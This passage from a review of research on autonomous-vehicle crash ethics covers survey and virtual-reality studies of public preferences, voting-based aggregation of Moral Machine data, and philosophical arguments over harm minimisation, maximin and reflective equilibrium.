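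The experiments make it less clear whether people think a car should sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Most of Mayer and colleagues' participants sacrificed the passenger, although those in the passenger's role in the fourth experiment did not. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, also varied people's viewpoint, and a majority of their participants sacrificed the passenger even when they took the passenger's viewpoint. Yet few of the Americans surveyed in 2015 had approved of that sacrifice. Approving of a sacrifice is a different task from choosing between two deaths, and the samples came from different countries, so it is hard to say which difference produced the gap.

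### Injury in place of certain death

Almost all of these studies treat a collision as a death. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced death with a stated chance of serious injury or death. Its participants, all Americans on Mechanical Turk, programmed a car that would come upon five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall and endanger its driver, or carry on and endanger the pedestrians. Participants then watched a simulation of the car doing what they had chosen.

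The first experiment, with 94 people, gave the driver and the pedestrians the same risk of injury, from 10% to 90%. The level of risk should make no difference to someone who only wants to minimise injuries. Hitting the wall leads to 0.1 expected injuries at 10% risk and 0.9 at 90%, while hitting the pedestrians leads to 0.5 and 4.5, five times as many in each case. But participants became less willing to hit the wall as the shared risk rose, though the effect was modest. This suggests that people give their own safety extra weight when the danger is serious, and are more willing to protect others when it is slight.

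In the second experiment, 276 people faced every combination of low, medium and high risk to each side. They swerved more often when the driver's risk was lower and when the pedestrians' risk was higher. The third experiment tested at what level of risk people would switch. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, 111 people could tell the car always to hit the wall, always to carry on, or to hit the wall only if the pedestrians' risk exceeded a threshold they chose. A strict harm minimiser would set the threshold at a fifth of the driver's risk, because there are five pedestrians. If the driver faces a 50% risk, for example, anything above 10% for the pedestrians justifies hitting the wall. The participants' average threshold also rose with the driver's risk and stayed below it. This average is rough, because de Melo and colleagues entered everyone who always chose the wall as 0 and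 everyone who always carried on as 100. It therefore combines different policies, and few individuals may have chosen a threshold near it.

The last experiment tested how other people's behaviour affects the answers. The driver's risk was always 90%. Some of the 200 participants read that between 55% and 85% of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk. Others read that only 5% to 35% had. After each round they also saw the choices of three fellow drivers, which were generated by a computer script. Participants hit the wall more often when they believed that others did, but many still chose it when they believed that most others did not, so they did not all follow the selfish logic of the 2015 social dilemma. A made-up statistic also changed their answers easily, which suggests that surveys may not reveal a settled public view.

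### Staying in lane and braking

Unlike the cars in the Moral Machine, real cars can nearly always brake, and the outcome of swerving is uncertain. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) included both of these features in two studies with a total of 1,638 people. In the first, a car had to either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and either action could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned how likely each collision was, while others learned that the probabilities were unknown.

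When people had the probabilities, their judgments shifted considerably as the figures changed. Their judgments varied much less without probabilities. They seemed to treat staying in lane and braking as the reasonable default, even where it did not minimise expected loss, meaning the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, if braking in lane leaves a 50% chance of hitting one person and swerving leaves a 40% chance of hitting another, swerving has the lower expected loss, but someone who follows the default would still want the car to brake in lane.

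In the second study, participants judged the car's behaviour after it had hit somebody. A bad outcome usually makes people judge the decision behind it more harshly, even one they would have accepted beforehand. Meder and colleagues found that this happened less when the car had stayed in its lane than when it had swerved. This finding may matter more to companies and regulators than the first result, because the public will mostly judge a car's behaviour after an accident.

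The preference for staying in lane fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that inaction is the most popular impartial rule. It seems to conflict with the many studies in which people swerve to save a larger group, but participants in those studies are told that more people will certainly die if the car goes straight on. Perhaps people want a strong reason to leave the lane, such as a known difference in the number of deaths.

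### Decisions in virtual reality

A sketch and a written description give people little sense of being in traffic, so *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car, with a headset and noise-cancelling headphones. The car moved at 36 kilometres an hour through fog that hid everything more than 55 metres ahead. When people appeared in both lanes, the driver had four seconds to decide whether to change lanes. The screen went black five metres before the collision. The analysis covered 189 people.

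In 95.4% of trials they hit one person rather than two, four or six, whichever lane they had started in. Numbers mattered less when the driver's own life was at stake. On a mountain road they could avoid a group only by driving towards a chasm:

| People on the road | Trials in which the driver chose the chasm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | about 70% |

These averages combine people who made quite different choices. Of the participants, 39% sacrificed themselves every time, 20% never did, and 17% switched once the group reached a certain size. The remaining 24% followed no consistent pattern.

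Age had a strong effect. About 90% of participants saved a child rather than a standing adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult rather than an elderly person. Participants also seemed to consider who was more likely to be seriously injured. When choosing between a standing man and a kneeling man, whose head was lower, they spared the kneeling man 62% of the time. The share who saved a child rather than an adult fell to 79% when the adult was kneeling.

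In another set of trials, the driver could save a group only by mounting the pavement and killing an uninvolved person, who would otherwise have been in no danger. Even so, 85% of participants drove onto the pavement to save two people and about 92% did so to save three or more, although the researchers had made the kerb hard to miss, with a bump and a change of sound. Bergmann and colleagues note that the people on the road were not obviously at fault, and that drivers might act differently if the group had stepped out carelessly.

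In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to let people see the car from the pedestrian's position as well. According to Mayer and colleagues, pedestrians favoured themselves, but both passengers and pedestrians agreed that the car should save the larger number. In the first of their studies, the two groups disagreed only where the passenger seemed likely to be seriously harmed.

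Time pressure might also have changed the answers. In seven studies, Frank and colleagues found that people who decided intuitively moved towards deontological judgments, which depend more on duties and prohibitions than on total harm. But nearly everyone in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator was able to pick out the smaller group in four seconds. Bergmann and colleagues also cite earlier work that reproduced questionnaire results on trolley problems in virtual reality.

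So immersion alone seems to change little, and some of the old problems remain. Drivers in the simulator had two lanes and no way to express a wish for equal treatment, so the fact that 90% saved the child does not address Bigman and Gray's objection. Seeing a chasm through a headset also need not make anyone afraid of dying in it, which Bergmann and colleagues admit is a particular weakness of the trials on self-sacrifice.

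### Traffic without a crash

Removing the unavoidable crash is the largest departure from the Moral Machine. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, sex and federal state, where a driverless car should drive when it has a vehicle on each side. Each person saw one of 29 scenes and could move the car left or right in 99 small steps. Red bars showed how the chance of a collision with each neighbour changed. That chance was always very small, any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles, and the car could not hit both neighbours. The overall chance of a crash was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle.

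A rule of avoiding collisions would therefore always keep the car in the middle, while a rule of minimising expected deaths might move it towards the neighbouring car with fewer people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car on the left holds five people, the car on the right holds one, and the chance of hitting each from the middle is one in a million. Moving right might reduce the chance of hitting the left car to 0.6 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the right car to 1.7 in a million. The total chance of a crash would rise from 2 to 2.3 in a million, but expected deaths in the neighbouring cars would fall from 6 to 4.7 per million trips.

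With one person on each side, participants put the car almost exactly in the middle. They gave a neighbouring vehicle more room the more people it carried. When the car itself was empty, they moved it an average of about 2.2 steps away for each additional person, or roughly nine steps from the middle with five people on one side and one on the other.

In some scenes, participants were passengers in the driverless car, so leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. They still moved about 1.6 steps for each additional person, which was not significantly different from the shift when the car was empty. Even a slightly smaller shift would not have shown selfishness, because the passenger adds one death to either crash. The totals become six and two instead of five and one, which makes the proportional difference smaller. To account for this, Krügel and Uhl compared scenes with the same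 number of potential deaths and again found no significant difference between empty and occupied cars.

To check whether participants had simply misunderstood where they were safest, the researchers invited some of them back and asked where the passenger's risk was lowest. Of 108 people, 99 correctly answered that it was in the middle. When a cyclist replaced the single-occupant car on the right and the car on the left also had one occupant, participants gave the cyclist a little more room, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088). Every collision in this survey was fatal, so the cyclist being less protected than a car's occupant could not have been the reason for the extra room.

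Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, much as someone may enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a good chance of getting out. This may soften the social dilemma of 2015, but that dilemma was about which car people would buy, and the German participants were asked only where the car should drive, not whether they would pay for it. They also had to imagine only a small increase in a very small risk to themselves. Krügel and Uhl want the result repeated in a study where participants lose real money when "their" car crashes.

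Krügel and Uhl (2025) later compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* and found strikingly similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority departed from the rule of minimising the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine's clusters of countries differed largely over personal features such as age and status. Cultures may disagree less about how much room to leave a car with more people in it.

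### Who answers, and whether they would act on it

The Moral Machine's players were self-selected, but Bigman and Gray got closely matching forced-choice results from better samples in two countries. Self-selection therefore probably did not create the players' preferences, and the lack of a third option is the more serious flaw. However, we can infer little from this match about countries where only a small and unusual part of the population found the website.

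The later samples also have faults. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people, more than a fifth of those they had recruited for the main study, because they failed attention checks. Two-thirds of the drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator were men, and their average age was 24. Most of the other participants came from paid online panels in rich Western countries. Representative samples are feasible, since a study of one or two features doesn't need millions of people. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, for example, Habla, Kataria and colleagues put dilemmas about trading off lives to a representative sample of 1,317 people.

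People may not do what they say they would. In the best-known direct test, in 2018, the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets let volunteers choose between allowing five mice to receive an electric shock and diverting it to one. The volunteers did not know that the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, and people were more willing to shock the single mouse in the real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz in which people preferred to leave a harmful choice to chance both in hypothetical cases and when the decision had real stakes.

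Respondents will not be driving driverless cars, though, so how they would behave at the wheel matters less than whether they would ride in the cars, buy them, or turn against them after a death. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet record actual consumer choices, so researchers had only hypothetical ones. Robotaxis have only partly changed this. Passengers now choose a company every day, but they choose on price, waiting time and general reputation for safety, without knowing how its software would treat them in a dilemma.

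### Which preferences hold up

The table sorts the Moral Machine's preferences among people by how they have fared, with the most robust at the top.

| Preference | What happened when researchers changed the question |
|---|---|
| Save more people | Held with an equality option, from every viewpoint, in virtual reality and in ordinary traffic |
| Stay on course | Weak in the game, stronger when the car could brake and the outcome was uncertain |
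| Spare people crossing legally | Held on the sliders, but only a bare majority when people could ask the car to ignore it |
| Save the young | Strong in forced choices and on the sliders, but between 41% and 77% chose equal treatment when they could |
| Spare pedestrians rather than passengers | Depended on the respondent's own role and on how many people were on each side |
| Spare women and the fit | Gave way to large majorities for ignoring sex and fitness |
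| Spare people of high status | Gave way to equality, even among the Moral Machine's own players |

People still prefer to save more lives when the questions are made more realistic, but the strength of that preference varies between studies. Nearly everyone in the simulator hit one stranger instead of several, but only about half drove towards the chasm to save two. In ordinary traffic, people moved the car about nine steps out of 99 to protect four additional lives. De Melo and colleagues' participants did not strictly minimise harm either, since they became less willing to hit the wall as the shared risk rose. A planner needs a definite weight for each person's safety, and these studies do not provide a consistent one.

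## Can public preferences be turned into rules for cars?

The most literal way to turn survey answers into a rule is to let the respondents vote on each crash. A car has no time to ask them, so *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using statistical models to predict their votes. The researchers built a working system from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine. They meant it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way out of a dilemma and the law does not settle what it should do.

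### Models that vote

The system has four steps:

1. Describe each outcome by 23 features: how many of each of the 20 kinds of character die, the total number, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. For each player, find the weights on these features that best explain the player's choices. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
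3. Average the 1.3 million sets of weights into a single set.
4. In an emergency, score every outcome the car can still bring about with the average weights, and pick the highest.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model in step 2 adds random noise to each score. The probability that a player prefers outcome x to outcome z is then:

P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. When two outcomes have the same score, a player picks each half the time. With a gap of one point, they pick the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time, and with a gap of three points, 99.9% of the time. Step 3 speeds up the decision, since a car can apply one set of weights almost instantly but could not consult 1.3 million sets in time.

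A vote also needs a voting rule, and the usual rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts first places, the Borda count gives points for each position on a ballot, and Copeland's rule counts victories in head-to-head contests. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice hardly matters for their averaged model. The option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ballot.

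The proof works by swapping two options, a and b. The averaged model produces imaginary ballots by adding noise to the scores. If a scores higher than b, every ballot with a above b is at least as common as the same ballot with the two exchanged. Suppose that a rule that treats options alike chose b and rejected a. Exchanging a and b on the surplus ballots that rank a higher can only help b, so b still wins and a still loses. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names a and b switched, so the rule must now choose a. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can choose b and reject a.

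They also proved that under the Borda and Copeland rules the system is stable, meaning that removing losing options never changes the winner. Ordinary ballots don't guarantee this. Suppose half the voters rank five paths in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. The Borda rule gives four points for first place, three for second, and so on down to none for last, so x beats y by 6 to 5 for each pair of voters. If a parked van then blocks the losing paths u and v, and the remaining three are scored again, y beats x by 3 to 2. It would be hard to defend switching a car's path for that reason.

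### What the average hides

These proofs are correct, but they are about the imaginary ballots of the averaged model, and by that stage most of the disagreement between real people has gone. Suppose that 60 people rate outcome A one point above B, and 40 people rate B three points above A. The choice depends on how the designers combine the ratings:

| Way of combining the ratings | Choice |
|---|---|
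| Majority vote | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Average | B, by 0.6 points |
| Average, after scaling everyone's gap to one point | A, by 0.2 points |
| Median | A, by 1 point |
| One person, drawn at random, decides | A with 60% probability, B with 40% |

The average is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6, so B is ahead. About 73% of the ballots generated by the averaged model would favour B, and every reasonable voting rule would choose B. If the 100 people cast their own votes, with the noise the model assumes, A would get slightly more than half. The voting rules agree on B only because the preferences were averaged before the rules were applied.

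There is a case for letting the 40 win if they really do care three times as much, but the model can't measure how much anyone cares. It infers a three-point gap when someone almost always chooses one kind of outcome over another, so it gives more weight to consistent answers. A player who always picks the same side out of habit or prejudice will count for more than one who finds the choice difficult.

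Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count over the separate models of individual players in 3,000 test cases. The two methods picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten, so conflicts like the one between the 60 and the 40 seem to be uncommon in the Moral Machine data. The test did not measure whether the individual models were accurate, and they may not have been, because the system had to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 choices per player. In a simulation with only ten features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models led to the right group decision 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention later work that improves the estimates by assuming that players resemble one another. They also describe a food charity in Pittsburgh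 where a few dozen donors, volunteers and recipients answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Averaging also gives minorities less than a proportional say, even when everyone's preferences count equally. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a population of two groups, each unanimous, and gave every person's set of weights the same overall size. They then looked only at cases in which the groups disagree, where the minority gets its way less often the more its weights differ from the majority's. By their formula, a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of these cases if the two sets of weights are unrelated (at right angles), and in only about 13% if they are nearly opposite (at an angle of 150 degrees).

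All this assumes that people answer honestly. Players of an online game had little reason to lie, but people would have a reason if their survey answers were used to program real cars. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel whatever the minority reports and bring the average exactly to where the majority wants it. If both groups exaggerate, either they reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, and the majority wins every disputed case, or they never reach such a point, which happens when the groups are close in size and strongly opposed.

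Other methods have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but in the two-group case the majority always wins. Drawing one person at random and using that person's weights produces honest answers and gives the minority a fair share on average, but it lets a stranger's opinions govern everybody's safety. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the original method to other definitions of the better option, including the one that a majority prefers, and finds that these definitions coincide for the usual statistical models of preferences. It adds that the process needs protection against people who lie or vote several times. These drawbacks don't rule out aggregation, but somebody has to choose between the methods on grounds of fairness, and the survey results cannot settle that choice.

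### From rankings to risks

Even a ranking of outcomes that everyone shared would not be enough to decide what a car should do, because it doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose everyone agrees that it is best if nobody dies, worse if an adult dies and worst if a child dies. One path carries a 10% risk of killing a child and the other a 50% risk of killing an adult. The ranking is consistent with counting a child's death as twice as bad as an adult's, or ten times as bad. If it is twice as bad, the first path has an expected harm of 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the car should take the first. If it is ten times as bad, the figures are 1.0 and 0.5, so the car should take the second.

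The scores in the voting system can't meaningfully be multiplied by probabilities, because they come from choices between certain deaths and mostly reflect how consistently people chose. No Moral Machine scenario offered an outcome in which everybody lived, so the data don't show how bad a death is compared with no death at all. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the data lack probabilities and degrees of harm, but they regard this as a shortcoming of their prototype that better data could repair. They are partly right. The experiments by de Melo and colleagues and by Krügel and Uhl did ask about risk, and someone could fit a similar model to answers of that kind. But people in those experiments did not weigh risks by any constant rule, so the model would have to smooth over their inconsistencies.

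### Training software on human judgments

The newest attempts borrow a technique that AI companies use to shape chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) applied this technique to a program that takes over from a car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The program can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right.

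The study used 200 written scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. A rulebook gave the "correct" answer to each under two theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that killed the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Separately, human raters compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Their preferences made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

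Trained this way, the program gave the utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The Kantian version learned its rule reliably, but since the answer never varied, this only confirmed that the training worked. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the program accurately learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

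The study had only two raters, far too few to support this conclusion. The researchers concede that their finding is about this pair's preferences and that individual quirks could account for it. Swerving left was the correct answer in half the scenarios, yet the program trained on feedback never did it, although it often swerved right. A preference for heroism or inaction doesn't obviously explain why left should be worse than right. The researchers' graphs show the predicted reward levelling off while the true reward kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences. A technical failure may therefore explain at least part of the low score.

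The experiment is more useful for showing a problem with the word "accuracy". If the raters are the authority on what is right, the program trained without them should count as the inaccurate one, whereas there was no need to ask them if the rulebook is the authority. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues more generally that using dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms misuses philosophical thought experiments.

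Other researchers have put the Moral Machine's questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly because developers may build such models into driving software. In a 2024 study of four models, Kazuhiro Takemoto found that their answers broadly matched human preferences for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but tended to be more uncompromising. In the larger study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the answers from commercial models and from open models with more than ten billion parameters were fairly close to people's. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models' answers gave excessive weight to particular principles.

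These studies measure how closely language models' answers match the preferences people showed in forced choices. A model that matched them perfectly would favour executives over homeless people, so a close match is not in itself a reason to let a model drive. How a model answers in text also does not necessarily predict what it would do as part of a car's planner.

### The authority of the majority

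The British philosopher John Harris thinks it is a mistake to base rules for cars on public preferences. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine researchers, in which they find out what the public prefers, claim that the public therefore accepts those preferences, presume that acceptance amounts to a moral licence, and conclude that cars may kill people outside the vehicle to protect those inside. He rejects all four steps. He argues that a vote can no more settle moral questions than it can settle the shape of the earth, and that real public morality developed slowly through history, art and experience, whereas the experiment collected snap answers to a computer game.

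Harris also appeals to the law. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to survive. In 2000, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker would die, but only after long argument about that one case. He thinks these cases show how much care a mature democracy takes before it lets anyone impose death on an innocent person who has not consented.

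Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, answer him point by point. They say that democracies can change their laws, and that public preferences are a normal reason to do so within the limits of constitutional rights. The sailors acted in an emergency, whereas regulators write their rules in advance. If the law forbids a car to choose between two groups, both may die when the car could have saved one. They also argue that philosophers can be wrong as well as majorities, citing research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of questions.

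Harris misdescribes the Moral Machine in places. Its researchers said that public preferences should not be the main arbiter of policy, and its players slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, so their answers give little support for killing pedestrians. His criticism applies better to the voting system, whose designers claim that aggregated opinion can automate ethical decisions where no agreed principles exist, although they too put legal constraints first. His point about consent still holds, because a person on the pavement may not have agreed to what the majority chose, however large that majority is.

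The French philosopher Hubert Etienne also objects to moving from describing opinions to prescribing behaviour, and *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Etienne, 2020) warns against any normative use of the experiment. According to a summary with the same title (Rigley, 2022), he argues that the players were disproportionately tech-savvy, that nobody can tell whether their clicks expressed what they thought was right, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He says that people settle hard moral questions by reasoning and debate, and that a machine that decides by votes breaks the chain of responsibility because it isn't a moral agent. In a talk about this work, Etienne called theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

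The point about responsibility seems the weakest of these, since a company that installs a set of weights has made a decision and can be held responsible for it. The point about uninformed beliefs is harder to answer. Defenders of aggregation reply that individual mistakes cancel out in a large group. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A larger group therefore cancels random errors but makes shared ones more likely to decide the result. The preference for high-status people in the Moral Machine results, which its researchers suspect was an implicit bias, is probably a shared error, so adding more players to the 1.3 million would not remove it.

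The case against majority rule is strongest when the majority wants to discriminate. Some studies with trolley dilemmas have found that people favour compatriots over foreigners and, in some cases, discriminate by race or class. Hardly anyone thinks a car should act on these preferences, however many people share them. Paulo and colleagues, who defend surveys, agree that a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons has to be set aside. They give the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes for saving the elderly. An engineer could delete offending features such as sex and status from the model so that they no longer affect any score, but would need a moral argument to decide which features to delete, because the survey results don't show which ones are offensive.

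### Collective reflective equilibrium

The main middle position is an attempt to supply that argument while still using the survey. It starts from reflective equilibrium, a method that the American philosopher John Rawls developed from the 1950s on. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and adjusts both until they cohere. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) adapts this method for public policy. The judgments come from surveys of the public, and the principles come mainly from theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, look for the policy that fits both. Rawls's method would also have them revise the theories, but they need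 a policy and cannot wait for philosophers to agree.

Savulescu and colleagues argue, against Harris, that moral theories themselves rest on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers with unusual lives, so relying on theory alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with the tyranny of a small minority. They also think that public support gives a policy some legitimacy in a democracy, though not enough to justify a bad policy.

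The procedure filters preferences twice. The first filter removes unreliable data, such as answers that depend on mood, wording or question order, answers from people who did not understand or had no time to think, and samples that leave out part of the population. This step also includes checking whether people do what they say they would. In a medical example from Savulescu and colleagues, fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, but more than 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so.

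The second filter compares the remaining preferences with moral theories. A preference that most reasonable theories reject must be discarded, however popular it is, and one that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues use three theories to test three of the Moral Machine's preferences and a fourth, for saving non-disabled people, from their own study. The Kantian theory, as in Germany's ethics code, forbids any distinction by personal features. Utilitarians maximise well-being, and contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know which person in the crash they would be.

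| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Keep |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Discard |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least if the age gap is large | Open |
| Save non-disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe disabilities only | Open |

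Contractualists can argue for saving the greater number by comparing chances of survival. Someone equally likely to be any of six people has a five in six chance of surviving if the car saves the group of five, but only one in two if a coin decides. The public seems to agree with saving more people. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin between five and one. People in the same study mostly saved the person who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss when it was as small as 40 years against 41. One resulting suggestion is that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

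The survey adds little here to what the theories would have decided alone. It makes no difference for sex, because all three theories rule out the preference for saving women and would do so even if every player shared it. It makes a small difference for numbers. Two theories already favour saving the larger group, and Savulescu and colleagues use the survey to help overrule the third, which they call "wildly inconsistent" with what the public thinks. But the two-to-one count depends on which theories are included. Adding another theory opposed to trading lives would produce a tie, and the public's view would then matter much more.

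The survey should matter most where the theories disagree, as they do about age. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for such cases, but suggest giving more weight to the theories that best match public opinion as one option. That would favour saving the young if the preference passed the first filter. They think it does, because players of different ages, incomes and beliefs answered alike, and it made no difference whether people saw pictures or read descriptions. But adding an option to treat people equally also changes the presentation, and in the studies that did this, support for saving the young depended heavily on how the option was worded. By the procedure's own standards, the preference is not yet robust enough to decide between theories. A better survey might change this, for instance by using realistic age gaps and saying exactly what the car would do if it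 treated both people equally.

Researchers can also use moral theories to improve the questions in the next survey. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine did not report how people regard responsibility for creating the danger, a factor that both Harris and the German code emphasise. Utilitarians would care about responsibility only for its consequences, such as whether a rule discourages recklessness, while contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve. The theories may well conflict here too, so public opinion could carry real weight once a survey has asked about responsibility.

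## What rules do moral theories give?

Savulescu and colleagues used moral theories as a check on public opinion. Designers could also skip the survey and work out directly what each theory requires of a car. The results differ, as an invented emergency shows. A pedestrian steps out in front of a driverless car with one passenger. There is a cyclist in the cycle lane on the left and a wall on the right. The car cannot stop in time, and its planner estimates each person's risk of death on three possible paths:

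| Path | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Swerve into the cycle lane | 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Swerve towards the wall | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The total is the expected number of deaths. Driving into the wall slightly endangers even the people outside the car, because the car might clip the pedestrian on the way or bounce back across the road.

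Under harm minimisation, the car takes the path with the lowest total expected harm, which is into the cycle lane. Under maximin, it takes the path on which the worst-off person fares best, which is towards the wall, where nobody's risk is above 0.30. The third rule forbids redirecting danger towards an uninvolved person, here the cyclist, so the car can only brake, even though braking has both the highest total and the highest individual risk.

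### The lowest total

A utilitarian would choose the cycle lane, because they consider every death equally bad and 0.40 is less than 0.45 or 0.51. But many people are not utilitarians, and a government that imposed the rule on them would owe them a reason they could accept. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller tried to give one that appeals only to self-interest. Hübner and White (2018) set out this argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* and then argue against it.

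Gogoll and Müller begin with a social dilemma like the one in the 2015 surveys. Even altruistic owners would end up choosing cars that protect passengers, to avoid being exploited, so Gogoll and Müller want a common rule for all cars. To decide what that rule should be, they point out that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, and conclude that each person should treat every position as equally likely. With three positions, a person's own risk is:

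(1/3 × passenger's risk) + (1/3 × pedestrian's risk) + (1/3 × cyclist's risk) = total risk / 3

That comes to 0.17 for braking, about 0.13 for the cycle lane and 0.15 for the wall. Dividing by the number of people never changes the order of the paths, so the path with the lowest total always gives a person in this state of ignorance the best chance. The economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning in the 1950s to argue that a just society would distribute resources on utilitarian lines.

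The argument weakens once people know something about how they travel, as nearly everyone does. Someone who always travels by car would choose braking, which gives them a risk of 0.01. Someone who always cycles would also choose braking, which gives them a risk of 0. A person without a car who walks and cycles equally often would choose the wall, because their average risks would be 0.25 for braking, 0.19 for the cycle lane and 0.075 for the wall. Most people are passengers, pedestrians and cyclists at different times, as defenders can reply, but not in equal proportions, and the calculation depends on those proportions.

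A better reply is that people should choose as if they did not know their own position, because it is unfair to shape a common rule to one's own advantage. Hübner and White note that Harsanyi used ignorance as a moral requirement in this way, whereas Gogoll and Müller present it as a fact about crashes. Treating ignorance as a requirement makes the rule depend on a particular idea of fairness, so it loses the advantage of needing only self-interest.

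Hübner and White's main objection is that the same reasoning would justify killing people for their organs. In 1975 John Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, imagined a "survival lottery" in which everybody has a number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs and none are available, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who has it and transplant their organs. Each draw kills one person and saves at least two, so anyone who doesn't know whether they will fall ill is more likely to survive with the lottery than without it. Harris acknowledged the strong intuition that such a killing is unacceptable.

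Harm minimisers have a good answer from Philippa Foot. A surgeon who leaves the healthy person alone kills nobody, since the patients die of their illnesses. The driver of Foot's runaway tram will kill someone on either track, so all of the driver's duties are duties not to kill, and it makes sense to break as few of them as possible. A car about to hit someone seems to be in the driver's position, and Hübner and White admit that Foot might see it that way. So the lottery does not refute harm minimisation for cars, but it does weaken the argument from ignorance, which treats the surgeon and the driver alike and would support the lottery as much as the cycle lane.

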